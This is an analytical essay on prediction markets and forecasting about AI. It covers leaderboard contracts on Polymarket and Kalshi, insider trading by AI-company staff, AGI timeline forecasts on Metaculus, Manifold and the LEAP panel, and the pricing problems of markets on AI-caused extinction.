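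On Polymarket, traders choose a company, and any eligible model from that company can win. Kalshi's monthly contracts each name one model. In December 2026, Kalshi checks the leaderboard at 10 a.m. on the last day and Polymarket checks it at noon, so a change at the top between the two checks could produce different winners. The tiebreakers also differ. In August 2025, Polymarket broke ties alphabetically, so Google would have won a tie with xAI, according to Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?*. Polymarket now compares unrounded scores first.

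Suppose everybody gives Google's three leading models chances of 60%, 20% and 15%. Polymarket's Google contract should then trade at 95 cents, the sum of the three, while Kalshi's most expensive Google contract should trade at 60 cents. Someone comparing the two prices might think that Polymarket's crypto users were more confident in Google, even though the two crowds agree.

| Period | Winning company | Polymarket volume | Kalshi volume | Months when a model listed on Kalshi won |
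|---|---|---|---|---|
| August to November 2025 | Google | $22.6 million | $1.5 million | 4 of 4 |
| December 2025 and January 2026 | Google | $65.3 million | $2.0 million | 2 of 2 |
| February to June 2026 | Anthropic | $94.0 million | $6.2 million | 5 of 5 |
| July to September 2026 | Anthropic | $15.7 million | $2.1 million | 1 of 3 |
| October 2026 | Google | $4.2 million | $0.1 million | 0 of 1 |

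Polymarket's total is about $202 million, 17 times Kalshi's. The ratio is rough because DeFi Rate's Kalshi figures value each contract at the $1 it might pay, while its Polymarket figures are the site's own event totals. These totals also seem inconsistent with Asterisk's count of about $25 million for all AI contracts on both sites, since Polymarket's December 2025 contract alone exceeded that. Asterisk may have counted only the markets open at one time. Either way, these contracts are much larger than the typical AI contract, and the busiest ones drew more money than Kalshi's 2024 contract on control of the House.

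In three months of 2026, every model that Kalshi had listed lost. Anthropic had the top model in two of those months, but Kalshi's customers couldn't bet on that model because it wasn't listed. Signed errors calculated from the listed models would make traders look too optimistic about all of them, but part of the error arose because the list left out the winning model.

Good results on these contracts are also weaker evidence of forecasting skill than they seem. The winner changed only twice in 15 months, so a person who always bet on the previous month's winner would have been right 12 times out of 14. A well-informed crowd could have shown its knowledge by predicting the changes in February and October 2026.

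These contracts could show whether traders overrate a particular company, but not whether they expect fast progress, because some company always comes first, however slowly AI improves. In August 2025, people paid 16 to 52 cents for Yes in Accrue's *Will OpenAi have the top AI model on August 31?*, and Google won. It would take repeated losses like this to suggest that OpenAI's fame was pushing up its price.

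Very little is known about who trades these contracts. Accrue shows the leading accounts' pseudonyms and purchase prices but not their owners' identities. In *Gamblers now bet on AI models like racehorses*, Raab (2025) described enthusiasts searching social media and obscure websites for clues, and interviewed a day trader who had made $10,000 betting against GPT-5, though reporters tend to interview winners. PYMNTS's *AI Model Betting Is the New Fantasy Football* cited a report that Kalshi's AI volume had grown tenfold since the start of 2025, which presumably brought in many first-time traders of these contracts.

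### Traders who work at AI companies

The best-documented insider at an AI company is a former OpenAI employee whose name and trades are secret. OpenAI fired the employee, who, according to one of its executives, had "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets". Wired broke the story in February 2026, and Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes it at length.

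Wired also reported that Unusual Whales, a financial data company, had flagged 77 positions in 60 Polymarket wallets as suspected insider trades on OpenAI events since March 2023. These included bets on the release of GPT-5 and of Sora, OpenAI's video generator. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched a web browser, 13 wallets with no trading history bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome.

The Information found a smaller case in December 2025. A handful of accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new model by the 13th. GPT-5.2 came out on the 11th, and four of the accounts made over $13,000 between them.

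These suspicions of insider trading are unproven. Unusual Whales chose wallets partly because they were new and made large bets, so newness and size can't count as further evidence against them. It would help to know how many new wallets made large bets on the wrong outcome. Some well-timed bets also have innocent explanations. Digital Money Box mentioned speculation that insiders were using new accounts to buy GPT-5 contracts, but attributed the rising price to press leaks and public remarks by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. A better test would compare how often large first bets win on product releases with how often they win on events whose outcome nobody can know in advance.

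In the one prosecution involving an AI company's employee, the Google engineer mentioned earlier is accused of betting on the company's confidential search data, not on AI progress. *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, alleges that the engineer risked about $2.75 million. Google said that the data came from a tool available to all employees, according to OPB's *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million* (2026). If so, far more people than the team that compiled the list could have made such bets.

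In *FBI Claims Google Employee Won Over $1M On Polymarket Bets*, Hively (2026) credits a blockchain engineer with first noticing the account. American courts may still struggle with such cases because, according to an analysis in Law360, Polymarket's ban on Americans lets the defence argue that the trades had little to do with US commerce.

### What insiders do to a price

Prediction markets have courted people with inside information on the grounds that it adds signal, according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. Inside information can make forecasts more accurate. Suppose a contract on a model's release is at 40 cents, and an employee who knows that the release is tomorrow buys 10,000 Yes contracts at an average of 50 cents, pushing the price to 60 cents. The Brier score of the published forecast improves from 0.36 to 0.16, and the employee makes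 $5,000 at the expense of the people who sold the contracts.

Other traders can amplify the effect. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective describes bots that look for patterns of possible insider trading and alert people to bet in those markets. If insiders are behind the pattern, the price becomes accurate sooner. But anyone can open a dozen new wallets and make large purchases, so the same bots could help someone push a price in the wrong direction.

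The gain in accuracy also comes late. The browser bets all came within 40 hours of the launch, which is less than 2% of the life of a 90-day contract. Someone who checked the price a month earlier would not have benefited.

The harm can last longer, because market makers protect themselves against insiders. Suppose that Yes and No are equally likely, a share m of orders comes from people who know the answer, and all other orders are random. When somebody buys Yes, the chance that Yes is right is then (1 + m)/2. To break even, a market maker has to charge at least that much for Yes and bid no more than (1 − m)/2. If insiders send one order in ten, the break-even prices are 55 and 45 cents. An honest trader who works out that the chance is 53% can't profit from trading at those prices, so the price doesn't reflect what the trader knows.

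Insiders also make a biased crowd harder to detect. An employee who knows a release date trades on that knowledge rather than on loyalty or a shared prior. If insiders set the price in the last days before a release, the signed error will be small then, even if everyone else on the site had been far too optimistic or pessimistic for months. Tests for a shared expectation about AI should therefore use prices from well before the event.

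Law360's *Kalshi To Start Requiring Employer Info For Certain Markets* reports that Kalshi will make users verify their employer before they trade some contracts. If those include AI contracts and Kalshi shares the data with researchers, as it did with its 2024 election records, researchers could measure for the first time how many traders in those contracts work at AI companies and how much of the money is theirs.

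## Forecasts of when AGI will arrive

The questions about when AGI will arrive are still open, so nobody can calculate a signed error for them yet. But one can compare the venues with each other and with groups of people chosen in other ways, and the differences are large. Metaculus's forecasters give even odds of a general AI system by late 2030, while the median on one expert panel is 2050. However, the panel and the forecasters answered different questions, and the venues' questions also differ from one another.

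### The questions and the latest figures

Metaculus's main AGI question is when somebody will devise, test and announce the first "general AI system". A single system must meet all of the question's conditions, which include reliably passing a two-hour adversarial Turing test. In this test, judges exchange text, images and audio with the system and with real people, and try hard to tell them apart. In the second half of 2026, Metaculus listed about 1,900 forecasters on the question, with a median forecast of 8 November 2030. The crowd gave a 25% chance of success by March 2028 and a 75% chance by October 2036.

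A separate question covers a "weakly general" system. The tests for such a system include solving the maths part of a US college entrance exam from a picture and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*.

Manifold's questions leave more to judgement. For example, *Will we get AGI before 2028?* resolves YES if someone creates and announces a system that can "theoretically perform any intellectual task that a human being can". A moderator adds in a note that a companion market on the year of AGI will be considered first, and that staff will look into the details only if that market suggests YES. Traders therefore have to predict how moderators will decide as well as how AI will progress.

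Neither real-money market has a usable question about AGI itself, but both have offered contracts on whether OpenAI will announce that it has reached AGI. Kalshi's contract resolves on OpenAI's own statement, according to the rules in *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a listing of the contract by the crypto wallet company Solflare. In late 2025, The Information reported that prices on the two sites implied an 11% to 15% chance of an announcement in 2026.

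| Venue | Event | Forecast | Participants and volume | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | First general AI system | Median 8 November 2030 | 1,900 forecasters | Second half of 2026 |
| Metaculus | First weakly general AI system | Median 3 September 2027 | 1,800 forecasters | Second half of 2026 |
| Manifold | AGI created and announced before 2028 | 15% | 305 traders, 150,000 mana | May 2026 |
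| Manifold | AGI created and announced before 2029 | 29% | 249 traders, 94,000 mana | April 2026 |
| Manifold | AI passes a high-quality Turing test | Mean 2046 | 1,100 traders, 1.1 million mana | May 2026 |
| Manifold | Copy of Metaculus's general AI question | Mean 2036 | 23 traders | December 2025 |
| Manifold | OpenAI announces AGI before 2027 | 12% | 10 traders, 2,400 mana | March 2026 |
| Kalshi | OpenAI announces AGI before 2027, 2028 or 2030 | 15%, 26%, 44% | – | April 2026 |
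| Polymarket | OpenAI announces AGI during 2026 | 11% to 15% (range shared with Kalshi) | – | Late 2025 |

The Manifold and Kalshi prices date from before the autumn of 2026, when AI solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics. They may well have risen since.

### Why Manifold's dates look so late

Manifold's copy of the general AI question uses the same criteria as Metaculus's, so differences between their forecasts shouldn't come from the wording. In April 2025, the mean on Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* was 2036. Two months earlier, the median on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030. Manifold's users seem to expect general AI about six years later than Metaculus's, which would be odd given how much the two groups have in common.

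Much of the gap between the two crowds, and possibly all of it, comes from comparing a mean with a median. In February 2025, Metaculus's crowd put the chance of AGI at 25% before October 2026, 50% before April 2030 and 75% before April 2038, so its median was April 2030. If the dates in the four quarters of that forecast average roughly 2026, 2028, 2034 and 2056, the overall mean is 2036. An average of 2056 for the last quarter is quite plausible, since that quarter starts in 2038 and 1.7% of the total probability lay beyond 2199. Fitting a lognormal curve, which has a long tail of late dates, gives a mean of about 2038 if anything after 2100 counts as 2100.

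The Manifold figure was also stale. Only 23 people had traded, and the figure was 2036.04 in both April and December 2025.

The Turing-test market, Manifold's *AGI When?*, ought to be more reliable because it has 1,100 traders. But its mean jumped from 2036 in March 2026 to 2046 in May. Traders bet on individual years, and they treat 2049 as covering every later year too. In April, traders on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2029?* put the chance at 29%. If the Turing-test traders had agreed, their mean could have been no later than

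0.29 × 2028 + 0.71 × 2049 ≈ 2043.

The definitions differ. One commenter argued that an AI might match people at everything useful and still fail the test, because nobody will ever train one to lie well enough to pass. That argument applied equally in March and May, so it doesn't explain a ten-year jump, though a few large bets might. The 2046 figure also looks strange next to a Metaculus question that Barnett (2020) wrote about the Turing test in a bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. In October 2025, 525 Metaculus forecasters gave AI an 85% chance of passing that test before 2030.

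Readers can easily mistake Manifold's mean dates for medians, the dates by which traders think an event has even odds of happening. A commenter noticed that the Turing-test page showed 2031 while the chances for 2025 to 2029 added up to 62%, which puts the median in 2029 or earlier. The Information reported that Manifold's traders gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving before 2036. If that date came from one of these means, the traders' median was probably some years earlier.

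### Why Kalshi's price was higher than Manifold's

In April 2026, Kalshi's price for OpenAI announcing AGI before 2028 was 26%. A month later, Manifold's price for AGI before 2028 was 15%. Taken at face value, these prices suggest that traders on Kalshi, many of whom bet on sports, were more bullish on AI than traders on Manifold, which grew out of the rationalist community.

Wording could account for all 11 points. OpenAI might announce AGI without having built anything that Manifold's moderators would accept, or another company might get there first. Suppose traders on both sites think that AGI has a 15% chance of arriving before 2028, and that OpenAI would announce it in half of those cases. Let f be the chance that OpenAI announces AGI when it hasn't arrived by Manifold's definition. Then

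0.15 × 0.5 + 0.85 × f = 0.26,

so f is about 22%. Anyone who thinks AI companies exaggerate could believe that.

The gap nearly disappears when the questions are worded the same way. For an OpenAI announcement before 2027, Kalshi was at 15% and Manifold's *AI Singularity (props)* was at 12%, although only ten people had traded the Manifold contract.

The cost of tying up money could account for about half of the gap. Someone who holds a contract to the end gets nothing until it settles, and could have earned interest elsewhere in the meantime. If a buyer thinks a contract is 60% likely to pay $1 in four years, and could earn 5% a year on other investments, the contract is worth

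$0.60 / 1.05⁴ = $0.49.

It is tempting to conclude that prices on distant events are always too low, and that 49 cents on such a contract really means 60%. But people who buy No have to wait for their money too. A 40% chance of $1 in four years is worth 33 cents, so this trader will buy No only if Yes costs more than 67 cents. Anywhere between 49 and 67 cents, the trader does nothing. For a contract that pays in T years, the width of this idle range is

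1 − 1/1.05ᵀ,

which is 18 points at four years and 39 points at ten. A price can stay anywhere inside the range even if everybody agrees that it is wrong. On Astral Codex Ten, a commenter who was apparently on Manifold's team accepted that long-range markets can be inaccurate for this reason, and suggested loans as one solution.

Kalshi's contract had about 20 months to run. Yes traded at 26 cents, so No cost 74 cents. A trader would have expected buying No to beat a 5% annual return only if they put the chance of an announcement below about 20%. The price could therefore have been about 6 points too high without anyone having a financial reason to correct it.

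Two things would reduce this effect. If an exchange pays interest on open positions, traders give up less by holding them. Interest of 3% a year would narrow the four-year range to between about 55 and 63 cents. Traders can also sell early, so someone who expects others to agree with them within a month doesn't need to wait until 2028.

Thin trading alone could explain the gap. Manifold's contract had attracted 305 traders over its life, but its listed liquidity was only about 1,100 mana. If that corresponds to a pool of 1,100 shares of each kind in the simple formula given earlier, a bet of about 190 mana, less than a fifth of what a new user starts with, would have raised the price from 15% to 26%. Other users' standing offers might have absorbed some of that bet, and someone might have reversed it later, but there was never much mana behind the 15% price.

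Manifold's users may still expect AGI sooner than Kalshi's, with the difference in wording hiding it. But the two prices could differ even if both crowds held the same views, so the gap is almost no evidence about either crowd.

### Experts, superforecasters and Anthropic's staff

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Most of the experts work on AI or study its effects. The 277 experts who answered the survey for *Wave 2* (2025) included 63 computer scientists, 57 industry professionals, 60 economists and 97 research staff at think tanks.

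The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median arrival date for a demanding version of AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The institute asked them in April and May 2026 about a commercial AI system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

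Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, the experts' probability of AGI by 2039 falls from 25% to about 20%, and it doesn't reach 50% until around 2057. Metaculus's crowd gave its own version of AGI a 75% chance of arriving by October 2036.

The definition explains part of this. An AI could pass a two-hour conversation test long before it could beat the best accountants, lawyers and film editors at an affordable price. The institute also asked when most panelists would *agree* that AGI exists. A panelist who expects AGI in 2040 and then five years of arguments about it should answer 2045. According to comments on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised an earlier report after readers found an error in how it had handled a question framed this way.

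In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, polled its staff and US adults about a narrower milestone, whether AI will be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Its report, *The AI expectations gap* (2026), found that 91% of the staff who responded and 39% of the adults expected this. An AI capable of such a discovery could still be bad at most office jobs, so an employee could expect that capability by 2030 and also agree with LEAP's date of 2050.

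Selection is stronger among Anthropic's staff than among Metaculus's users. People who expect AI progress to stall soon are unlikely to join an AI company, and many employees will get richer if progress continues. Staff also see unreleased models, so it is unclear how much of the 52-point gap comes from belief and how much from information. However, the two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do, so most of their disagreement must be about how quickly it will improve.

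### Biased or better informed

Critics of the technology communities can make a strong case that the way people join them skews their forecasts toward early dates. Someone who thinks AGI may be near has a good reason to spend time forecasting it. Someone who finds the idea silly might enter 2150 once and never return to reaffirm it. The people who remain read the same blogs and look at each other's forecasts. Many of them know a lot about AI, but that isn't an independent reason to trust their dates, because they may have studied AI only after becoming convinced that it would soon matter.

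Metaculus users' forecasts have also been too early before. The Decoder reported a median of January 2026 for weakly general AI, and that month passed with the question still open. In December 2024, the median on the Metaculus question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* was December 2026, and it later moved to September 2027. The site's early forecasts of other AI milestones also overestimated progress. Superforecasters, who were not selected for an interest in AI, give much later dates.

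The open question is weaker evidence than it seems, because it can't resolve until someone runs a single system through the whole odd list of tests. The superforecasters' later dates are harder to dismiss, although the superforecasters answered a more demanding question.

The first evidence in favor of the technology communities is how their forecasts have changed. According to The Decoder, Metaculus's date for weakly general AI was 2050 in early 2020. About a year before the article was published, the date was October 2042, and it then moved more than 16 years earlier. If most of the crowd had joined because they believed AGI was imminent, their forecast probably wouldn't have started at 2050. They seem to have changed their minds as AI improved.

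Other groups have since moved in the same direction. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* cited an older survey in which the median superforecaster gave even odds of AGI by 2081, and by 2026 the superforecasters' median was 2047. The two surveys may have defined AGI differently, but that probably doesn't explain the whole 34-year difference. The panel has also raised its estimate of how much AI will matter by 2040. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, superforecasters' average answer on a ten-point scale of technological importance rose by 0.39, experts' by 0.20 and the public's by 0.07. Superforecasters have moved towards the communities' views, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the communities were simply wrong.

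Between February 2025 and the second half of 2026, Metaculus's median date for general AI moved from April 2030 to November 2030, a smaller delay than the passage of time alone would have produced. In February 2025 the crowd had put about a fifth of its probability on dates before mid-2026. Once those dates had passed without general AI, spreading that fifth over the remaining dates would have moved the median to about the end of 2032, using the same lognormal curve as before. The actual median was two years earlier, so the crowd had become more confident of fast progress or had gained members who already were.

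Manifold's traders probably became less optimistic about AGI arriving soon. Manifold's market *Will we get AGI before 2030?* stood at 61% in April 2025. A year later, its market on AGI before 2029 stood at 29%. If the 2030 market had still been at 61%, traders would have been giving AGI a 32% chance of arriving in 2029 alone, which seems high for one year.

The best evidence that experts underestimate the pace of AI progress comes from their shorter-term forecasts. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete 80% of the time, based on how long the tasks take humans. When LEAP's survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview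 of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was already more than four-fifths of the increase that the median expert expected by the end of the year.

Progress in mathematics surprised the experts more. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous problems, each with a $1 million prize. If the chance were the same every year, 60% by 2040 would mean about 7% by November 2026. That month, a mathematician at Anthropic released a proof of one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude, according to the newsletter Understanding AI in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026).

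Neither surprise shows that the technology communities did better, because showing that would require their forecasts on the same questions from the same weeks. Success in mathematics and software is also weak evidence about the dozens of other occupations in LEAP's definition, where AI may improve more slowly.

Metaculus stores each user's past forecasts, which could help show why its median AGI date moved earlier. If the same people moved their dates from 2050 to the 2020s as new models came out, that would suggest they learned from watching AI. If existing members barely changed their dates and the median fell because newcomers gave early ones, the shift would more likely reflect a change in who was forecasting.

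LEAP's experts offer another way to test whether early forecasts come from following AI closely or from belonging to the forecasting and rationalist community. Its computer scientists and industry professionals presumably follow AI closely. The institute could ask them Metaculus's question word for word, along with whether they use forecasting sites or read rationalist blogs. If following AI closely leads people to expect AGI early, those who do neither should also answer around 2030. An answer around 2050 would suggest that the early forecasts probably come from belonging to the community.

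The most direct test would be to post LEAP's short-range questions on Metaculus and Manifold on the day the panel answers them, then calculate each group's signed errors. If the communities are biased, their forecasts should be too high and the panel's about right. If they are better informed, their forecasts should be about right and the panel's too low. METR's measure would suit this test well because it yields a new result each time a strong model appears.

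## Forecasts of AI catastrophe

If a forecast of human extinction comes true, nobody will be left to score it or to pay the people who were right, whereas a forecast that AGI will arrive by 2040 can be scored in 2040.

*Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) gathered estimates of "p(doom)", the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The highest was 99.99%, from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of AI, said 10% to 20%, but added that anybody who gives such a number is making a wild guess. On this subject, market prices set by hundreds of traders are mostly no more disciplined than these individual estimates, although they look it.

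### What an extinction contract pays

Take a trader who thinks AI has a 20% chance of wiping out humanity by some date, and who can buy YES at 5 cents. On an ordinary contract the purchase would earn 20 − 5 = 15 cents on average. On this one, the possible results are:

| Purchase | Humanity survives | Humanity is wiped out |
|---|---|---|
| YES at 5 cents | Lose 5 cents | Nobody collects the $1 |
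| NO at 95 cents | Gain 5 cents | Nobody misses the 95 cents |

Money is only worth having in the middle column, and the trader's 20% estimate doesn't affect that column. Someone who holds YES to the end can't gain, so even a person who is 90% sure of extinction would do better financially to buy NO.

That alone would lead sellers to push the price to almost nothing, but the return is too low to justify tying up money, as with distant AGI contracts. Buying NO at 86 cents earns about 0.2% a year until 2100, so nobody has much financial reason to sell YES at 14%, or even at 50%.

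Buyers of YES can still profit by selling early. If alarm about AI grows and the price rises from 5 cents to 12, they make 7 cents per contract. But they are betting on how worried other traders will be, and they need someone to buy a contract that can't pay out.

Eliezer Yudkowsky built a Manifold question around this kind of resale. It asks whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2030, but Manifold will void it in 2027 and return everyone's mana. Until then, profits and losses count towards each trader's wealth, so someone who buys low and sells high has more to bet elsewhere. *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a comparison of forecasts apparently written in early 2025, found this question at 13%, while a similar one without the early ending stood at 5%. The design may have weakened the incentive to buy NO, or people who share Yudkowsky's views may have been more likely to find his question.

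### Polls weighted by mana

Dillard's Manifold question on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2100 stood at 14% in June 2026. It had 814 traders and a volume of 4.2 million mana. That is about 5,200 mana per trader, five times what a new account starts with.

In *AI Doom Markets*, a list of such questions, a reader of Kendiukhov called them "mana-weighted polls". Scrooge McDuck, a user who writes questions about AI disasters, also thinks the prices behave like opinion polls and aren't very informative. If so, the 14% is an average of what people want to say, weighted by how much mana they spend saying it. Even a sincere YES buyer who holds to the end can only lose mana here, so one can't tell sincere belief from expressive trading by looking at the trades.

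In early 2025, Manifold's questions on whether AI would wipe out humanity before 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150 all stood at 12% to 13%. Traders may have believed that the danger would be over by 2060, which is a defensible view if superintelligence comes soon. It seems more likely that they were estimating whether AI would ever kill us and paying little attention to the date.

A second oddity is harder to explain away. The creator of a Manifold question on extinction from any cause before 2030 noted that it was priced below the question on extinction from AI alone, which is impossible if both prices are probabilities. In an ordinary market, a trader could make a certain profit by buying YES on the lower-priced question and selling YES on the higher-priced one. But YES on an extinction question never pays, because no one would be left to collect. The trader does better to buy only NO on the higher-priced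 question, so there is no arbitrage to bring the two prices together.

Forecasts on these markets are close to those in expert surveys, at roughly 5% to 10%. Defenders of the markets conclude that most traders must be answering in good faith, but traders may instead have copied the surveys. The 2022 survey of AI researchers had a median of 5% for "extremely bad" long-run outcomes such as extinction, as recorded in Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI*. A trader with no prospect of a payoff has little reason to do original research, and a published survey is an obvious source. Manifold's price history could help test this explanation by showing whether the price moved towards the survey's median when the results came out.

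Manifold's 14% is nearly three times the survey's 5%, even though the survey assumed that human-level AI would arrive, set no deadline and counted outcomes other than extinction, all of which should have raised the researchers' number. Manifold's traders therefore seem more worried than AI researchers were in 2022. One would expect this from a site that grew out of the rationalist community, but four years of AI progress could also explain it.

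### Samotsvety's 25% and Metaculus's 2%

Samotsvety is a small group of forecasters with strong records, mostly from other forecasting sites. In Samotsvety (2022), 11 members put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25%. A reader pointed out that Metaculus's figure was 2% to 2.5%, and asked how two groups of good forecasters could differ by a factor of ten.

Samotsvety and Metaculus were forecasting different events. Samotsvety estimated the chance that AI systems would take control against people's wishes, regardless of how many people died. It excluded futures in which another catastrophe came before sufficiently advanced AI, which raised the estimate slightly. The Metaculus figure came from its Ragnarök series, which counts deaths and defines a catastrophe as a fall in the population of at least 10% within five years. Other questions in the series cover the cause and whether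 the fall reaches 95%.

More recent Metaculus forecasts show how much the definition matters. The table multiplies these forecasts, using late 2025 figures from *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017) and *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024). The 50% in the third row is from early 2025.

| Event by 2100 | Chance given the row above | Cumulative chance |
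|---|---|---|
| Population falls by at least 10% in five years | – | 35% |
| AI is the cause | 27% | 9.5% |
| The fall reaches 95% | 50% | 4.7% |
| The survivors die out within 20 years | 22% | 1.0% |

Forecasts on the same site imply a probability of between 1% and 9.5% for an "AI catastrophe", depending on how many deaths the term requires. The 1% estimate is rough because the 22% used to calculate it covers population collapses from any cause. It is close to Metaculus's direct forecast of 1% for extinction from all causes, which draws on about 1,700 forecasters.

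Definitions probably don't account for the whole gap in 2022. The figures of 25% and 2.5% could describe the same beliefs only if just one takeover in ten led to the deaths that Metaculus was counting, and few people who worry about takeovers think the risk of those deaths would be that low.

Samotsvety's figures provide a rare measurement of how membership in a community affects forecasts. Five of the 11 forecasters hadn't been highly engaged in effective altruism before they joined, and their combined estimate was 14%. If we ignore the extreme forecasts that the group dropped, the two averages imply an average of about 38% for the other six. Even 14% is around six times the Metaculus figure, so prior involvement in effective altruism explains only a small part of the tenfold gap. The evidence is thin, since it rests on five people who had chosen to join a group founded by effective altruists,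 and individual estimates in the full group ranged from 3% to 91.5%.

Most of the group had read or skimmed the same long report arguing that power-seeking AI is an existential risk, and had discussed it section by section over several weeks. The member who wrote up the forecasts guessed that fewer than 20% of Metaculus's AI forecasters had done as much work, and so gave Metaculus little weight. Spending several weeks on a report can make people better informed, but it can also give them a shared prior, particularly when the report argues for one side.

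Metaculus has a version of the payoff problem too. A forecaster who says 1% gains points if humanity survives, and if it doesn't, the lost points won't matter. Commenters there have joked that the best strategy is to enter the lowest number allowed. Betting against extinction on Manifold at least uses up mana, while forecasting on Metaculus requires no stake. These incentives, rather than differences between the sites' users, could explain some of the gap between Manifold's 14% and Metaculus's 1% or 2%.

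Since 2022, Metaculus's forecasts have changed more for milder AI disasters than for the worst ones. Its estimate of the chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity rose from about 4% in 2022 to 13% in early 2025, then fell to 9.5% late that year, if all three figures were calculated the same way. According to lbiii, its estimate of the chance that AI will cut the population below 5,000 by 2100 was 2% in October 2025, based on forecasts from only 76 people. Effective altruists seem to have stayed worried. In a survey published on the movement's main forum in 2026, 59 people at an event gave a median estimate of 25% for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100.

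### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Asking different groups the same question gives a better comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in 2022, when 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting threats to humanity. They argued in teams and tried to persuade each other, with incentives both to be accurate and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

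The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100 was 2.13%, the AI experts' was 12%, and Metaculus's forecast was 3.99%. The two groups in the tournament answered an identically worded question, so the gap between them comes from differences between the forecasters. They disagreed more about AI than about any other subject, according to Hadshar, and still disagreed after months of debate.

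Different expectations about AGI explain little of this gap. The superforecasters gave a 75% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2100 that AGI exists. The AI experts gave 87%, but only five of them answered the question, so that figure is unreliable. Dividing each group's estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe by its chance of AGI gives about 3% for the superforecasters and 14% for the experts, still nearly a fivefold difference. The experts also expected advanced AI sooner (2046 rather than 2060), which leaves more time for things to go wrong, but the groups disagreed mostly about what AI would do once it existed.

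Selection could have shaped the views of both the experts and the superforecasters. People who become experts on a danger usually thought it was serious to begin with. Superforecasters earned the title on questions that resolved within a few years, where assuming that dramatic things won't happen improves a forecaster's score.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared forecasters' scores on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by 2025. Participants had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all. They had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold level at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the AI experts had given it 8.6%. Across that and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%.

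The climate questions are a reason not to treat the experts' view of the risk as more credible just because they predicted AI progress better. Climate experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters did, but they were further from the truth. They predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, and the answer was 0.01 million. Experts in both fields seem to have expected a lot from their own technology, which turned out to be right in AI.

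Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy did not correlate significantly with views on long-run risk. The best short-term forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the worst. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) argues that combining such estimates only turns many baseless numbers into one. The tournament's medians were clearly more accurate than its typical participant, so the argument is too strong as a general rule about forecasting, but nothing in the results contradicts it for extinction.

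### Questions that can pay

Questions about smaller disasters avoid the payoff problem because surviving traders can collect their winnings. Scrooge McDuck wrote a series of questions on whether, before 2029, an AI disaster will kill at least 1,000 people, at least 10,000, and so on. The idea was that deaths in AI disasters might follow a curve like those for plagues and wars, where larger events are rarer, and that the prices on these questions would give some information about how likely the largest disasters are.

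The prices on these questions haven't been reliable. At one point traders gave at least 10,000 deaths a 56% chance and at least 1,000 deaths a 55% chance, although the larger toll can't be more likely than the smaller one. Most of the questions had fewer than 15 traders. In February 2026, prices in Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause* market implied a 78% chance that a rogue AI would cause at least a million deaths by 2100, but only eight people had traded. This contract can pay out, but hardly anyone wants to wait until 2100 for the payout.

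Yudkowsky raised a deeper objection on Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans*, arguing that in most cases where AI kills that many people, it kills everyone. The question can therefore pay out only in the narrow and rather unlikely case where some people survive. Somebody who expects a sudden takeover could be very worried about extinction and still give low odds to every smaller disaster. Ten years without a smaller disaster would not count against that person's view.

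Other questions reward surviving traders for predicting opinions. Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100* will be settled by a poll of experts that year on how much AI risk people should have seen in 2023. Those experts will know that the catastrophe didn't happen, so the old fears may well look exaggerated to them.

Questions about regulation are easier to resolve. Kendiukhov's include ones on an international moratorium by the end of 2033 and on military action to slow AI. But a trader who thinks AI is extremely dangerous may also think that governments will do nothing, so a low price for a moratorium doesn't show that traders are relaxed about AI.

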